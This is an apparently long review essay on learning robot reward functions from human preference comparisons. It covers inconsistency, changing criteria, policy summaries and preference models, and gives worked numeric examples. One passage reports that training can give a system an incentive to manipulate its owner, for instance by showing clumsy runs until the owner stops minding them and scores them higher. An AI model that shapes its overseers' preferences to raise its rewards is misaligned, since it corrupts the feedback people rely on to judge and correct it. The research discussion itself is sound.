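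Whether the extra time with FARPLS is worthwhile depends on why people were inconsistent. Suppose all the inconsistency came from random errors, every pair was equally hard, and nobody called a pair equal. The plain version's agreement of 0.79 on the repeats would then mean that about 12% of answers were wrong, and FARPLS's agreement of 0.89 would mean that about 6% were. An answer would carry 0.47 bits of information with the plain version and 0.68 bits with FARPLS. Both versions would yield about 0.04 bits per second, so a researcher could collect more answers with the plain version instead of using FARPLS. If people are instead leaving out a criterion or changing it as they go, more answers will not solve the problem.

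### When the interface supplies the criterion

One participant said he would fall back on features such as power use when his main criteria didn't separate two trajectories. He may have cared about power all along but had no figures for it, or he may have started to care because the interface showed it. FARPLS chooses which feature to chart by how many standard deviations the trajectory is from the average. It can therefore chart an unusual but unimportant value and leave out an important one.

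The same difficulty arises with social media feeds. Participants in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) often adopted, edited or reacted against the system's suggestions while they worked out what they wanted, and the paper recommends presenting suggestions as provisional. Slovic quotes an earlier work that compares survey designers to architects, who build a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. On that view, Lyu and colleagues helped to build the criteria they were collecting, and should be judged by how well they did it.

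Leaving people to manage alone also has drawbacks. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) introduced a shopping benchmark in which the simulated customer may need examples or explanations before forming a preference about some feature of a product. None of the five leading AI models they tested got above 56% accuracy in five turns of conversation. The models could find suitable items, but the conversations did too little to help the customer learn what they wanted.

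### What a late criterion can cost

Suppose again that a person comparing the two routes for the can ignores knocks for fifty answers, then applies the full penalty of 2 for the next fifty. The person chooses the clean route in half of the comparisons, so with the cost per metre held fixed, the learner estimates a penalty of 1, half the person's current penalty. The learner is also overconfident if it treats the penalty as constant, because a hundred answers then give a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 1.4, which excludes the current penalty of 2.

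Now the robot works at a table where avoiding the knock adds 1.5 m. The learned reward function subtracts 1.5 points for the detour and only 1 for the knock, so the arm drives into the can. The person would have wanted the detour, because they would subtract 2 points for the knock. The robot makes the same mistake wherever the detour adds between 1 and 2 m. When the detour is shorter or longer than that, the robot chooses as the person would.

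The cost depends on how much of the session passes before the person starts counting knocks:

| Answers that ignore knocks | Share of answers for the clean route | Fitted penalty per knock | Does the robot make the 1.5 m detour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 2.0 | Yes |
| 10% | 68% | 1.8 | Yes |
| 25% | 62% | 1.47 | No, but only just |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | No |

A short warm-up does little harm here. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and real people may change gradually and on several criteria at once.

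### A robot that expects the person to learn

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, gave the robot a model of a person who is still finding out what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts, and the player has to find the best arm by trying them. In the assistive version, a person and a robot play together:

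1. The person asks for an arm, based on the payouts so far.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees the payout. The robot never sees it, and has to infer it from what the person asks for next.

An arm could be a way of arranging a desk, which people may have to try before they know whether it suits them.

If the person already knows the best arm and asks for it most often, with some random slips, the robot can pull the arm they have requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. When the person is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose a new arrangement would please the person 80% of the time and the old one 50%. They try the new one, dislike it that day, and ask for the old one. The robot complies, so they learn nothing more about the new arrangement. They keep asking for the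 old one, and the robot counts every request as more evidence that they prefer it.

Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner playing a four-armed bandit for 50 rounds. Each pull earned one point or none. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total score.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of the learning | Robot assumes the person already knows |
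|---|---|---|
| Best arm so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same arm after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Arms that could still turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person already knew what they wanted, four of the five learners would have done better without it. With the right model of the learner, the robot helped all of them except the near-optimal one, which did slightly worse. Chan and colleagues attribute this small loss to their approximate training method.

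The second learner gained the most, even though its poor strategy abandons good arms after a single failure. It gained because the robot can infer with certainty from each request whether the last pull succeeded, so the robot can track the results and choose well for both of them. With help, this learner fell 3.5 points short of always pulling the best arm, compared with 3.2 for the best player without help. A person who reacts openly to the last thing the robot did may be easier to help than one who considers the whole history before answering.

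The robot's model of the learner doesn't have to be exactly right. A robot trained to help the first kind of learner in the table also helped the next three. But one trained for the third kind left the first kind 2.18 points worse off, so it would be useful to know how real people learn in such situations.

All of these learners were simulated, and their true reward never changed. In the model, the person's values already exist, but the person doesn't know them yet and learns them from the payouts. This is a middle position in the dispute over preferences. Someone who watches a video of an arm knocking over a can gets no payout and has to imagine how much they would mind. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the game to people who avoid risk, but made the rewards observable, which removes much of the difficulty.

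### Giving old answers less weight

A robot can allow for changes in a person's criteria by giving old answers less weight, without a theory of how people learn. In *Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization*, Kim, Lee and colleagues proposed such a method, called a discounted preference bandit, for robots that clean rooms or make coffee.

Suppose that in the session with the cans, each answer counts 5% less than the one after it. The fifty answers in which the person ignored knocks then carry only 7% of the total weight, and the fitted penalty rises from 1 to 1.84, so the robot would make the 1.5 m detour. But the estimate is about as uncertain as one based on 39 equally weighted answers, and the discounting adds this uncertainty even if the person's criteria never changed.

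Discounting also weakens evidence about things that stayed the same. The person who started to count knocks didn't change their mind about distance, so their early answers are still good evidence of how much each metre matters to them. *PEARL* (2026) gives the example of a user who first wants short answers from a language model and later prefers detailed ones, but wants accurate facts throughout. The method uses the model's prediction errors to decide what to forget. The researchers tested it in a simulation and on choosing between language models' responses, and they controlled the changes in both.

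*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) deals with people whose bodies adapt to the robot. After some practice, the same robot action may have a different physical effect on the user, even if the user still wants the same result. The method gives recent data more weight when it predicts these effects, and learns the user's preferences separately. With simulated users, leaving out an outcome that mattered to them sharply increased the error in the learned preferences, and did more harm than including irrelevant outcomes. Giving recent data more weight can't correct that kind of error, because if the reward function has no term for knocks, the robot can't learn a penalty for them from even the most recent answers.

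Comparisons make it harder to follow a changing objective. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) points out that many methods for changing objectives need a score or the direction in which it improves, and a comparison provides neither. Errors in estimating the score or direction can accumulate as the objective changes.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids some of this by keeping an explicit memory of each user's preferences. The agent asks for clarification before it acts and revises the memory from feedback afterwards, so it can update a user's favourite drink without changing their other stored preferences. This works best for preferences that people can put into words.

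### Learning, tiredness or a change of mind

How much weight an old answer deserves depends on why the person now answers differently. *AdaHome* (2026) includes tests of a smart-home assistant with users who switch from option A to option B for good (A, A, B, B) and users who switch once and go back (A, A, B, A). Both sequences start with A, A, B, so an assistant that adapts immediately will overreact to the second kind of user, while one that waits will adapt late to the first.

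Tired people may repeat the same answer more often. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the late batches, most clearly for two of them, while their agreement fell. If a program shows pairs of robot clips with the better one placed on the left or right at random, an attentive person's runs of same-side choices should average two. Much longer runs would suggest that the person had stopped looking at the clips.

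Repeated pairs are more informative if researchers also record the direction in which the answer changed. Suppose a person judges the two routes early in the session and again near the end, without remembering the first answer. Route A has the knock and route B is clean. The standard preference model predicts:

| Between the two answers, the person | A, then B | B, then A | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
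| did not change | 20% | 20% | 61% |
| started to count knocks | 53% | 7% | 39% |
| had counted knocks, then tired and answered at random | 13% | 37% | 50% |

The consistency score in FARPLS uses only the last column, where a person who has learned something does worse than one who is guessing. The other two columns tell them apart. But tiredness need not make people answer at random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's changing state might distort labels systematically. A tired person might stop noticing knocks and then mostly switch from B to A. If they returned to their earlier answers after a break, tiredness would be a likelier explanation than learning.

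Any such test also needs people who don't change. In the simulated conversations of *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), about 10% of the users keep the same preferences throughout. For the rest, the topic comes up in at least three sessions after the change, so that the assistant has a chance to show whether it has adapted. A robot likewise needs to ask about knocks again late in the session.

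Repeating a comparison can't distinguish learning from a real change of mind. A person who didn't see the knocks in the first fifty clips and a person who saw them but didn't care would both choose the clean route 27% of the time, then 73% once knocks mattered to them. The robot would have to ask a different question, such as whether the arm touched anything in a clip, or show an early pair again with the knock marked. If the person says they missed it, the later penalty probably reflects what they wanted all along. If they say it didn't bother them then, their early answers were correct at the time, and their view may change again. In *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, Baraka and Veloso (2015) modelled users whose tastes depend on what the robot has been doing, because they get bored or enjoy surprises.

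When a person really changes their mind, it is also unclear which preference the robot should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models a person whose reward function can change over time, so the same action can score well under one function and badly under another. The robot's behaviour can affect which one the person holds. The paper shows that existing training methods may then give a system an incentive to influence people in questionable ways. For example, a robot could show its owner so many fast, clumsy runs that the owner stops minding the knocks and gives it higher scores from then on.

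## Does it help to show people more of what the robot can do and has learned?

Several of the problems above arise because people have seen too little of what the robot can do. They don't know how long a normal route is, or whether the arm can still pick up a can it has pushed over. A designer could show them examples of the robot's behaviour before they start teaching, an overview of many behaviours while they teach, or signs of what the robot has learned from their answers.

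Researchers can test how well these aids improve people's understanding by asking them to predict what the robot will do. They can also train the robot on the preferences people give and measure how good the learned objective is. The two results may disagree, because someone who can predict every knock may still not have decided how much knocks matter.

### Watching the robot first

Familiarisation means showing people examples of a robot's behaviour before asking them to judge or predict it. Experimenters often include it because they assume it works. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested this assumption with videos of HERB, a two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle on a table.

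Participants first took a test with six situations. In each, they imagined how the arm would move, watched three videos, and picked the motion that matched what they had expected, or "none". They were then told to try to learn how the robot moves, watched 13 examples with the bottle in different places, and took the test again. Someone choosing among the three videos at random would be right 33% of the time.

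One group of 25 people watched motion from a standard planning program, which looks for a short path that stays clear of obstacles. Another 24 watched a less natural version, in which the arm moved its shoulder more so that it could move its wrist less, the opposite of what people do when they reach for something.

| Correct predictions | Before the examples | After the examples |
|---|---|---|
| More natural motion | 62% | 77% |
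| Less natural motion | 34% | 48% |

Familiarisation raised both groups' prediction accuracy by about the same amount, 15 and 14 percentage points. But even after seeing examples, the group that studied the unnatural motion predicted it less accurately than the other group had predicted the natural motion without any. When the natural motion was one of the three options, 48% of the first group's answers favoured it and 43% favoured the unnatural motion they had just studied.

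Accuracy was no higher when Dragan and Srinivasa showed further groups 21 or 29 examples of the unnatural motion. It was lower with 29, though they warn that this drop could be due to chance. With the natural motion, people reached 84% accuracy in situations that had appeared among the examples, but did not improve at all when the bottle stood at the far limits of the area.

These gains may overstate the effect of the examples, because everyone took the same test before and after seeing them, and no group took the test twice without seeing them. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that people may have learned from the first test what to look for.

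Another 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while feeling confident that its arm wouldn't hit them. After familiarisation they stood about 19 cm closer. On average they judged the safe distance well, but eight of the 16 stood too close. A good average doesn't make the group safe, because one person standing too far away doesn't make up for another being hit. Familiarisation made people more willing to rely on their predictions, even when those predictions were wrong.

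### Showing the wrong motion as well

In each session, all of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples came from one policy. In Variation Theory's terms, people saw generalisation, because the bottle moved while the policy stayed the same, but they saw no contrast with another policy. *Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) added that contrast in a preliminary online study.

Researchers programmed a robot arm to move in three ways: the standard planner's natural motion, and two motions in which the joints turned one after another, starting at either the wrist or the shoulder. People had to learn to recognise the wrist-first motion, which the researchers considered the hardest to predict. The familiarisation group watched the arm reach 14 targets with this motion. The contrast group saw only seven of those targets, but watched the wrist-first and shoulder-first motions side by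 side for each, with a label marking the correct one, so both groups watched 14 training videos. A third group had no training.

On the test, people picked the robot's motion from videos of all three. Without training they were right 2% of the time and nearly always chose the natural motion. The two trained groups, with about 20 people each, did much better:

| Correct answers | Familiarisation | Contrast |
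|---|---|---|
| All situations | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| Situations seen in training | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| New situations | 50.0% | 72.4% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.08), but the difference in new situations was (p = 0.01). Both tests were one-sided. The second also seems to treat each person's two scores as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

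The familiarisation group scored 52.4%, perhaps because they noticed that the joints turn one at a time but not the order in which they turn. Someone who noticed only that they turn one at a time could rule out the natural motion but would have to guess between the other two, and would be right half the time, which is close to the group's score. Variation Theory predicts this mistake, because someone who has never seen the order vary has no reason to notice it. The paper doesn't break down the group's errors, so this is only a guess.

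The test also favoured the contrast group, because one of the two wrong answers was the shoulder-first motion, which they had already seen labelled as wrong. Their advantage might be smaller against an unnatural motion that neither group had seen. Even so, they learned more from half as many targets. This supports using contrast when people have limited time, and it casts doubt on simply adding more examples of the same policy.

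In Dragan and Srinivasa's figures, familiarisation led to a significant improvement even when motion was less human-like, though from a lower starting point. Horter and colleagues instead describe that earlier experiment as showing that familiarisation stops helping for such motion.

Horter and colleagues tested only the contrast step of the Variation Theory sequence, which runs from repetition through contrast and generalisation to fusion. They left generalisation and fusion for later work. No participant saw the full sequence or the same steps in a different order, so the result supports contrast but doesn't test the four-step order. Their participants also didn't teach the robot anything, and neither did Dragan and Srinivasa's.

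### Picking the moments to show

A person can't watch everything a policy does, so researchers have written programs that produce policy summaries, which show a few selected moments. The programs differ mainly in their criteria for which moments matter.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) show people how a robot would act in critical states, where it is very important to take one particular action. They argue that for most tasks a few such states capture the essence of a policy. In their user studies, people who saw how the robot would act in these states could make better-informed decisions about relying on it.

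A related program, HIGHLIGHTS, uses the policy's own estimates of the future reward for each action. In one version, the importance of a situation is

importance = estimated reward of the best action − estimated reward of the second best

Suppose an arm can go around a can for a score of −3 or knock into it for −4. The importance is the difference between the two scores, which is 1. If the obstacle is a full glass of water and knocking into it would score −12, the importance is 9, and the summary will show the glass.

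Ranking scenes by importance is a sensible way to find out whether a robot is competent, but it can hide what a person needs to know to state a preference. Suppose a policy treats knocking a can as equal to 2 m of extra travel. The robot goes around the can when the detour adds 1.9 m and drives through when it adds 2.1 m. A viewer who saw both scenes could work out almost exactly how the policy weighs knocks against distance. But the program would rank both scenes near the bottom, because the two options in each are nearly equal, which gives each scene an importance of only 0.1.

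Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, describe a further problem for people who want to compare policies. Two policies may agree on everything important. A careful arm and one that ignores cans would both avoid the glass, so their summaries could look the same. Their own program, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for situations in which the two policies would act differently:

1. One policy runs in a simulator, and at every step the program checks what the other would do.
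2. When the two differ, the program lets the second policy take over for a few steps, records the result, and rewinds to the point where they parted.
3. The policies then swap roles, since whichever one is in charge determines which situations come up.
4. The program ranks the disagreements and shows the top few, with both policies on the screen at once.

To rank disagreements, the program puts both policies' estimates of how good a situation is on the same scale and adds them. It then compares the totals for the situations where the two policies end up. A disagreement ranks highly if both estimates are high for one policy's final situation and low for the other's.

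Amitai and Amir tested the summaries with people on a simulated motorway and on Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries were significantly better at picking the superior of two policies than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The DISAGREEMENTS summaries were also at least as good at conveying how the policies' behaviour differed. The experiments don't separate the effect of which moments were shown from the effect of how they were shown. DISAGREEMENTS showed the two policies together in the same situation, whereas HIGHLIGHTS made a separate summary for each, and aligned examples are easier to compare regardless of which moments are chosen.

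The ranking also suits only some differences between policies. By design, it gives a low score to policies that diverge and then converge, such as two cars that overtake on different sides. The two routes for the can may likewise both end with it delivered to the same place. If the only remaining trace of the knock is a fallen can that no longer affects the task, the disagreement scores about zero, even though a person who cares how the robot does the job would want to see it.

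Sequeira and Gervasio found with their video summaries that the choice of clips can make a robot look more or less competent than it is. If a policy fails from one starting position in ten, a summary of five clips can include one failure, which suggests a 20% failure rate, or none, which suggests that the policy never fails. A caption with the real failure rate would be a simple correction.

The best examples to show also depend on how the viewer predicts what the robot will do in other scenes. A person might expect it to act as it did in the most similar scene, or might infer its goal and predict from that. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) found in simulations that a summary made for one kind of reasoning leads to worse predictions when the viewer uses the other. In its study with people, participants reasoned in different ways, and a summary that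 matched their reasoning could help.

### An overview while teaching

Summaries come before the teaching, and someone else decides what goes into them. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead let people look around while they answer. Like FARPLS, their program groups similar behaviours, but it shows the groups to the person and lets them compare whole groups at once:

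1. The program measures how similar the recorded behaviours are, allowing for differences in timing, and sorts them into groups within larger groups.
2. It draws the result as a circular chart. The inner segments are single behaviours and the outer rings are groups, and the person clicks on either to see the videos.
3. The person chooses two groups, moves or removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to what they want.
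4. The program converts the answer into pairs, using each clip at least once. Groups of eight and five clips produce eight pairs.

Coloured lines on the chart show which behaviours the person has already compared. Grey lines suggest new comparisons on which several reward models disagree, but the person can ignore these suggestions. The chart leaves out the predicted rewards so that they don't influence the person's answers.

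Kompatscher and colleagues use the example of a robot learning to walk to explain why it might help to let people choose which clips to compare. Early on, most clips show the robot falling over. If the person only says that standing is better than lying down, the robot will learn to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forwards with lying still, and a person who can see the whole range of behaviours can look for them.

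The experiment tested three simulated users on six tasks, with five runs per task. The first user compared pairs and the second compared groups, and the program picked the comparisons for both based on disagreement between reward models. The third user also compared groups but picked them itself, using each group's true average reward to cover the range from bad to good behaviour evenly.

| Simulated user | Preferences collected, on average | Final reward compared with pairs | Final reward with equal numbers of preferences |
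|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groups picked by the program | 1,209 | 41.3% higher (not significant) | 0.00 |
| Groups picked by true reward | 690 | 69.34% higher (p = 0.009) | 0.92 |

The paper's headline result, 69.34%, comes from a simulated user who already knows the true reward of every group and uses it to decide what to compare. People who are still working out what they want don't know these rewards, so they can't choose comparisons this way.

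Part of the gain also came from collecting more preferences. When all three users supplied the same number of preferences, the advantage of the self-picked groups over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.078), and the groups picked by the program did significantly worse than pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues object that equal numbers are unrealistic, because collecting more preferences is the point of comparing groups. Their objection is reasonable if people can judge a group as quickly as a pair, which only a study with people can establish.

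The percentage is hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled the rewards from each task before averaging, and a percentage on such a scale depends on where its zero lies. On the original scales, the gain over pairs was about 1% on two of the tasks. For a two-legged walker learning to run, the reward rose from 92 to 603, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average.

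The study with people had ten participants, all with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. After half an hour of practice, they taught a simulated one-legged hopper with each interface for 21 minutes, and half of them started with pairs. The researchers gave them the objective, which was for the robot to move to the right. If two clips were about equal on that, the one in which the robot stayed higher was better.

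With the group interface, participants produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and a slightly smaller share of them was wrong (10.8% compared with 12.8%). The program derived these preferences, as pairs, from the group answers, so people didn't make 86.7% more judgements. Several pairs from one answer also give the robot less information than the same number of separate answers would, because if the person misjudged the groups, many of the pairs will be wrong.

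The resulting policies earned an average true reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, and were better in seven of the ten cases. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim the difference is significant. If the interfaces were equally good, one of them would still do better in at least seven of ten cases about a third of the time.

Participants found the group interface more efficient and useful, but harder to use. Even the participant who used it to train the best policy in the study called it "more cognitively demanding". People who had never trained a robot might find it harder still. The chart is abstract until one opens a group, and Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours in it. Since the participants knew the technology and had a written objective, the study measured how fast experts can express a criterion they already have, and does not show whether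 an overview helps people to find a criterion in the first place.

### Learning from what people look at

People who explore a robot's behaviours also leave a record of what caught their interest. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) presents a method, CLEA, that uses this record to identify which properties of behaviour people care about.

Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps to find lost items. Each person chose a video, a sound and a head movement to show, for example, that the robot was searching or had found the item. They could scroll through up to a hundred options at a time and try any of them on the real robot, or answer the program's questions by picking the best of three options it suggested. On average, they tried 73 options while exploring and answered 15 questions. Trying an option took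 about 9 seconds, and answering a question took 27.

Like CLARIFY, CLEA trains a neural network to place behaviours in an abstract space. It repeatedly takes two behaviours that a person tried and one that the same person ignored, or the reverse, and applies the penalty

penalty = max(distance between the matching two − distance to the odd one out + margin, 0)

Suppose someone tried a beep and a chirp but ignored a siren. If the beep is 4 units from the chirp and 3 from the siren, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. Training adjusts the sounds' positions to make the siren at least 1 unit farther from the beep than the chirp is. With data from many people, sounds that interest the same users end up close together. A robot can then use the positions as features when it learns a new person's reward function.

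Another 42 people ranked behaviours, and the researchers tested how well features from different methods predicted their rankings. Features trained with CLEA, combined with a standard method for compressing data, gave the most accurate predictions for videos and sounds. For head movements, an untrained network with random settings did as well as CLEA. A second test measured how quickly a simpler reward function came to match each person's favourite, and a version of CLEA was best in 13 of 15 cases.

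This evidence is about the learned preferences. Dennler and colleagues did not train a policy on them or ask whether exploring helped people understand Kuri. Exploring may well help people understand the robot, and it could help with the problem of criteria that form late. Some participants tried options unrelated to the signal they were designing, apparently to learn what the robot could do.

The same habit makes the record harder to interpret. A person may ignore a siren at first because they have not yet imagined needing a loud signal, and CLEA would count this as a lack of interest. Dennler and colleagues found that seemingly unrelated choices still helped predict what other people liked, so the noise seems to average out over a group, though it may not for one person.

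### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also need to know what the robot has learned from their answers. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, start from the idea that people already look for this in the robot's questions. Suppose a robot arm is learning to put away dishes. It has learned to stack them but not how high to carry them. If it selects questions only for information gain, it might show one run in which it carries a dish low and stacks it, and another in which it carries the dish high and doesn't stack it. The robot learns about the height from the person's answer. But the person sees it fail to stack the dish in one run and concludes that it hasn't learned to stack.

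To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what people infer from a question. Habibian and colleagues describe what the robot has learned by a list z. For each feature, z contains the average value the robot would produce if it acted now, and the standard deviation, which represents how unsure it is. They assume that people expect questions to resemble z:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(average and spread of the features in the question) − z‖²)

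Suppose the robot would stack perfectly (distance from the stack 0, spread 0) and carry the dish at an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. If a question shows two runs that both stack the dish, at heights 0.2 and 0.8, it matches z exactly and the exponential is 1. If the higher run leaves the dish 0.6 from the stack, the average and spread of that distance both become 0.3. The exponential falls to 0.84, and after three such questions the product is 0.58. The person's belief shifts towards other explanations, such as the robot being unsure about stacking.

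The robot then chooses the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ × the person's belief in what the robot has actually learned

The designer sets λ. At zero, the robot chooses questions only for its own learning, and at very large values it chooses them only to inform the person. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions gradually shift toward showing the person what it has learned.

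In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned. They correctly judged which of three preferences the arm was unsure about. A second survey of 50 people compared questions that varied two uncertain features at once against questions that varied one at a time, and found no significant difference in what people understood. Variation Theory suggests that varying one feature at a time should work better. But people may not have needed that help with only three features, and Habibian and colleagues expect questions that vary features together to work less well as the number of features grows.

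Two in-person studies of ten people each compared the combined rule with information gain alone on a real Fetch arm. In the first, each person answered eight questions per task and method. They found the combined rule's questions easier to answer, more revealing, and better focused on what the robot didn't know (p < 0.01 for each). After watching the behaviour the robot had learned, they rated it about the same for both methods (p = 0.233). Habibian and colleagues conclude that the robot learned equally well with both methods, but a study of ten people could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

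The second study tested whether people could use what they understood. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen by the combined rule, people recognised that the robot had learned where to put the cup but not which one to pick up. After twelve questions chosen for information gain alone, they were unsure about all three preferences. In a stacking task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six questions with the combined rule but answered all twelve with information gain alone.

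These questions improved people's understanding and saved them about six answers, with no detectable improvement in the objective. This is still useful, because a person who knows which preference the robot has missed can correct it if the interface allows. The interface in this study didn't, because the robot chose all the questions and could not learn about the cup from any answer.

The method has a drawback for people whose criteria are still forming. Habibian and colleagues prove that the robot's questions come to show what it has learned, but the proof assumes that the person's preferences are fixed and their answers consistent. One of the ten participants in the stacking task changed preferences several times, and the researchers could not say when that person's robot was ready. A robot that is confident about stacking will stack the dishes in nearly every question, so that people can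 see what it has learned. According to Variation Theory, seeing so little variation keeps people from thinking about stacking at all. Someone who would have preferred the dishes side by side may never see them that way, and may approve the robot for use before thinking of it.

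## What does the robot learn if people do not judge as its algorithm assumes?

A robot can learn the wrong objective even from someone who understands it well and has settled criteria, because its algorithm may make false assumptions about how that person judges and which criteria they use. The standard preference model assumes that people compare clips by partial return, the total reward within each clip. Most algorithms also assume that the features the robot measures include the person's criteria. When either assumption is wrong, the resulting errors don't average out as random mistakes do.

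### What a clip leaves out

Partial return counts only the reward within a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably choose the second.

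A preference model that allows for this needs to know how good the robot's position is at the start and end of a clip. The value of a situation is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect, on average, from there on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use it to define one alternative to partial return:

change in expected return = partial return + value at the end − value at the start

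Regret uses the same values but measures decisions instead of outcomes. The regret of a step is the value of the situation minus the reward the robot could expect from taking its chosen action and then acting perfectly. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and it is zero if every action was among the best available.

If every action has a predictable result, regret is the change in expected return with the sign reversed, so the two measures rank segments the same way. They can differ when outcomes depend on chance. In an example adapted from Knox and colleagues, a robot can take a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble gains half a point on average, so it is the better choice.

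| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot gambles and wins | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| The robot plays safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| The robot gambles and loses | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |

Someone who judges by regret would slightly prefer the failed gamble to the safe action, because gambling was the right decision. The safe action is much better by either of the other measures. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and the interface.

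The regret preference model keeps the standard formula and puts regrets in place of rewards, in reverse order because less regret is better:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

### Two coins or three steps closer

Suppose a delivery robot stands six steps from its goal. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. Two nearby coins are worth 1 point each and disappear when the robot collects them. In segment A, the robot takes three steps away from the goal and collects both coins. In segment B, it takes three steps towards the goal.

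| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | −3 | −3 |
| Coins | +2 | 0 |
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Distance left to the goal | 9 steps | 3 steps |
| Value at the end | 41 | 47 |
| Partial return plus value at the end | 40 | 44 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The best policy from the start goes straight to the goal and earns 50 − 6 = 44 points, so the regret is 44 minus the figure in the row above. Segment A loses 4 points because the robot takes three extra steps out and three back, and the coins make up for only two of those six steps.

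Segment A's partial return is 2 points higher, so the standard model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Segment B's regret is 4 points lower, so the regret model predicts that they will choose B 98% of the time.

Now suppose the person judges by regret and the learner assumes partial return. The rewards for taking a step and reaching the goal are given, and the learner only has to estimate the reward for a coin. Both segments have three steps, so only the coins can explain the person's preference for B. For the person to choose B 98% of the time, the two coins must make segment A worse by 4 points, so the learner estimates the reward for each coin as −2 points. A robot with this reward function would avoid coins when choosing between equally short routes, although the person likes coins.

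A more flexible reward model might explain the answers differently, for example by rewarding every step in the direction of B. The robot would then reach this goal but keep heading the same way if someone moved it.

The two preference models agree if both segments start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, and nothing depends on chance. The can's two routes meet these conditions, so regret and partial return both give 73% for the clean route. Clips of a second or two from the middle of a task usually don't meet them.

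### Regret depends on what people think is possible

A person who judges by regret relies on their conceptual model of what the robot could have done. Suppose they wrongly believe that a road behind the coins leads to the goal in three steps. Segment A then seems to end as close to the goal as segment B, and it also collects two coins. The person has the same reward function as before and still judges by regret, but now chooses A 88% of the time. The partial return model predicts the same rate, so one cannot tell from the answers alone whether a person is ignoring what comes after the segment or is mistaken about it.

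The next table shows the coin value that each learner would infer. The true value is 1, and the learner that assumes regret calculates regret from the real map.

| What the person believes | Their usual answer | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no road behind the coins (correct) | B, 98% | −2 | 1 |
| There is a road behind the coins | A, 88% | 1 | 4 |

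In the second row, the learner with the more accurate model of how people judge gets the worse result. If coins were worth 4 points, the detour would raise the score, so the robot would fetch them and score 40 points instead of 44 by the person's standards. The other learner gets the right value by luck, because its mistake about how the person judges cancels the person's mistake about the map.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and that this will be less true of people with less expertise. The assumption is therefore weaker for someone watching an unfamiliar robot arm.

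### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a simulated delivery van that moves one cell at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the trip. Each step loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and hitting a roadblock loses an extra point. Coins add 1 point and stay in place when the van drives over them, but that point at most cancels the penalty for the step, so the van can't build up points by collecting them. The researchers designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most positions.

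They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and trained them much more thoroughly than most studies of comparison queries do. The instructions expressed rewards as amounts of money and told people to maximise the van's profit. Between instructions, participants drove the van themselves on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then made two trips on the map used in the experiment.

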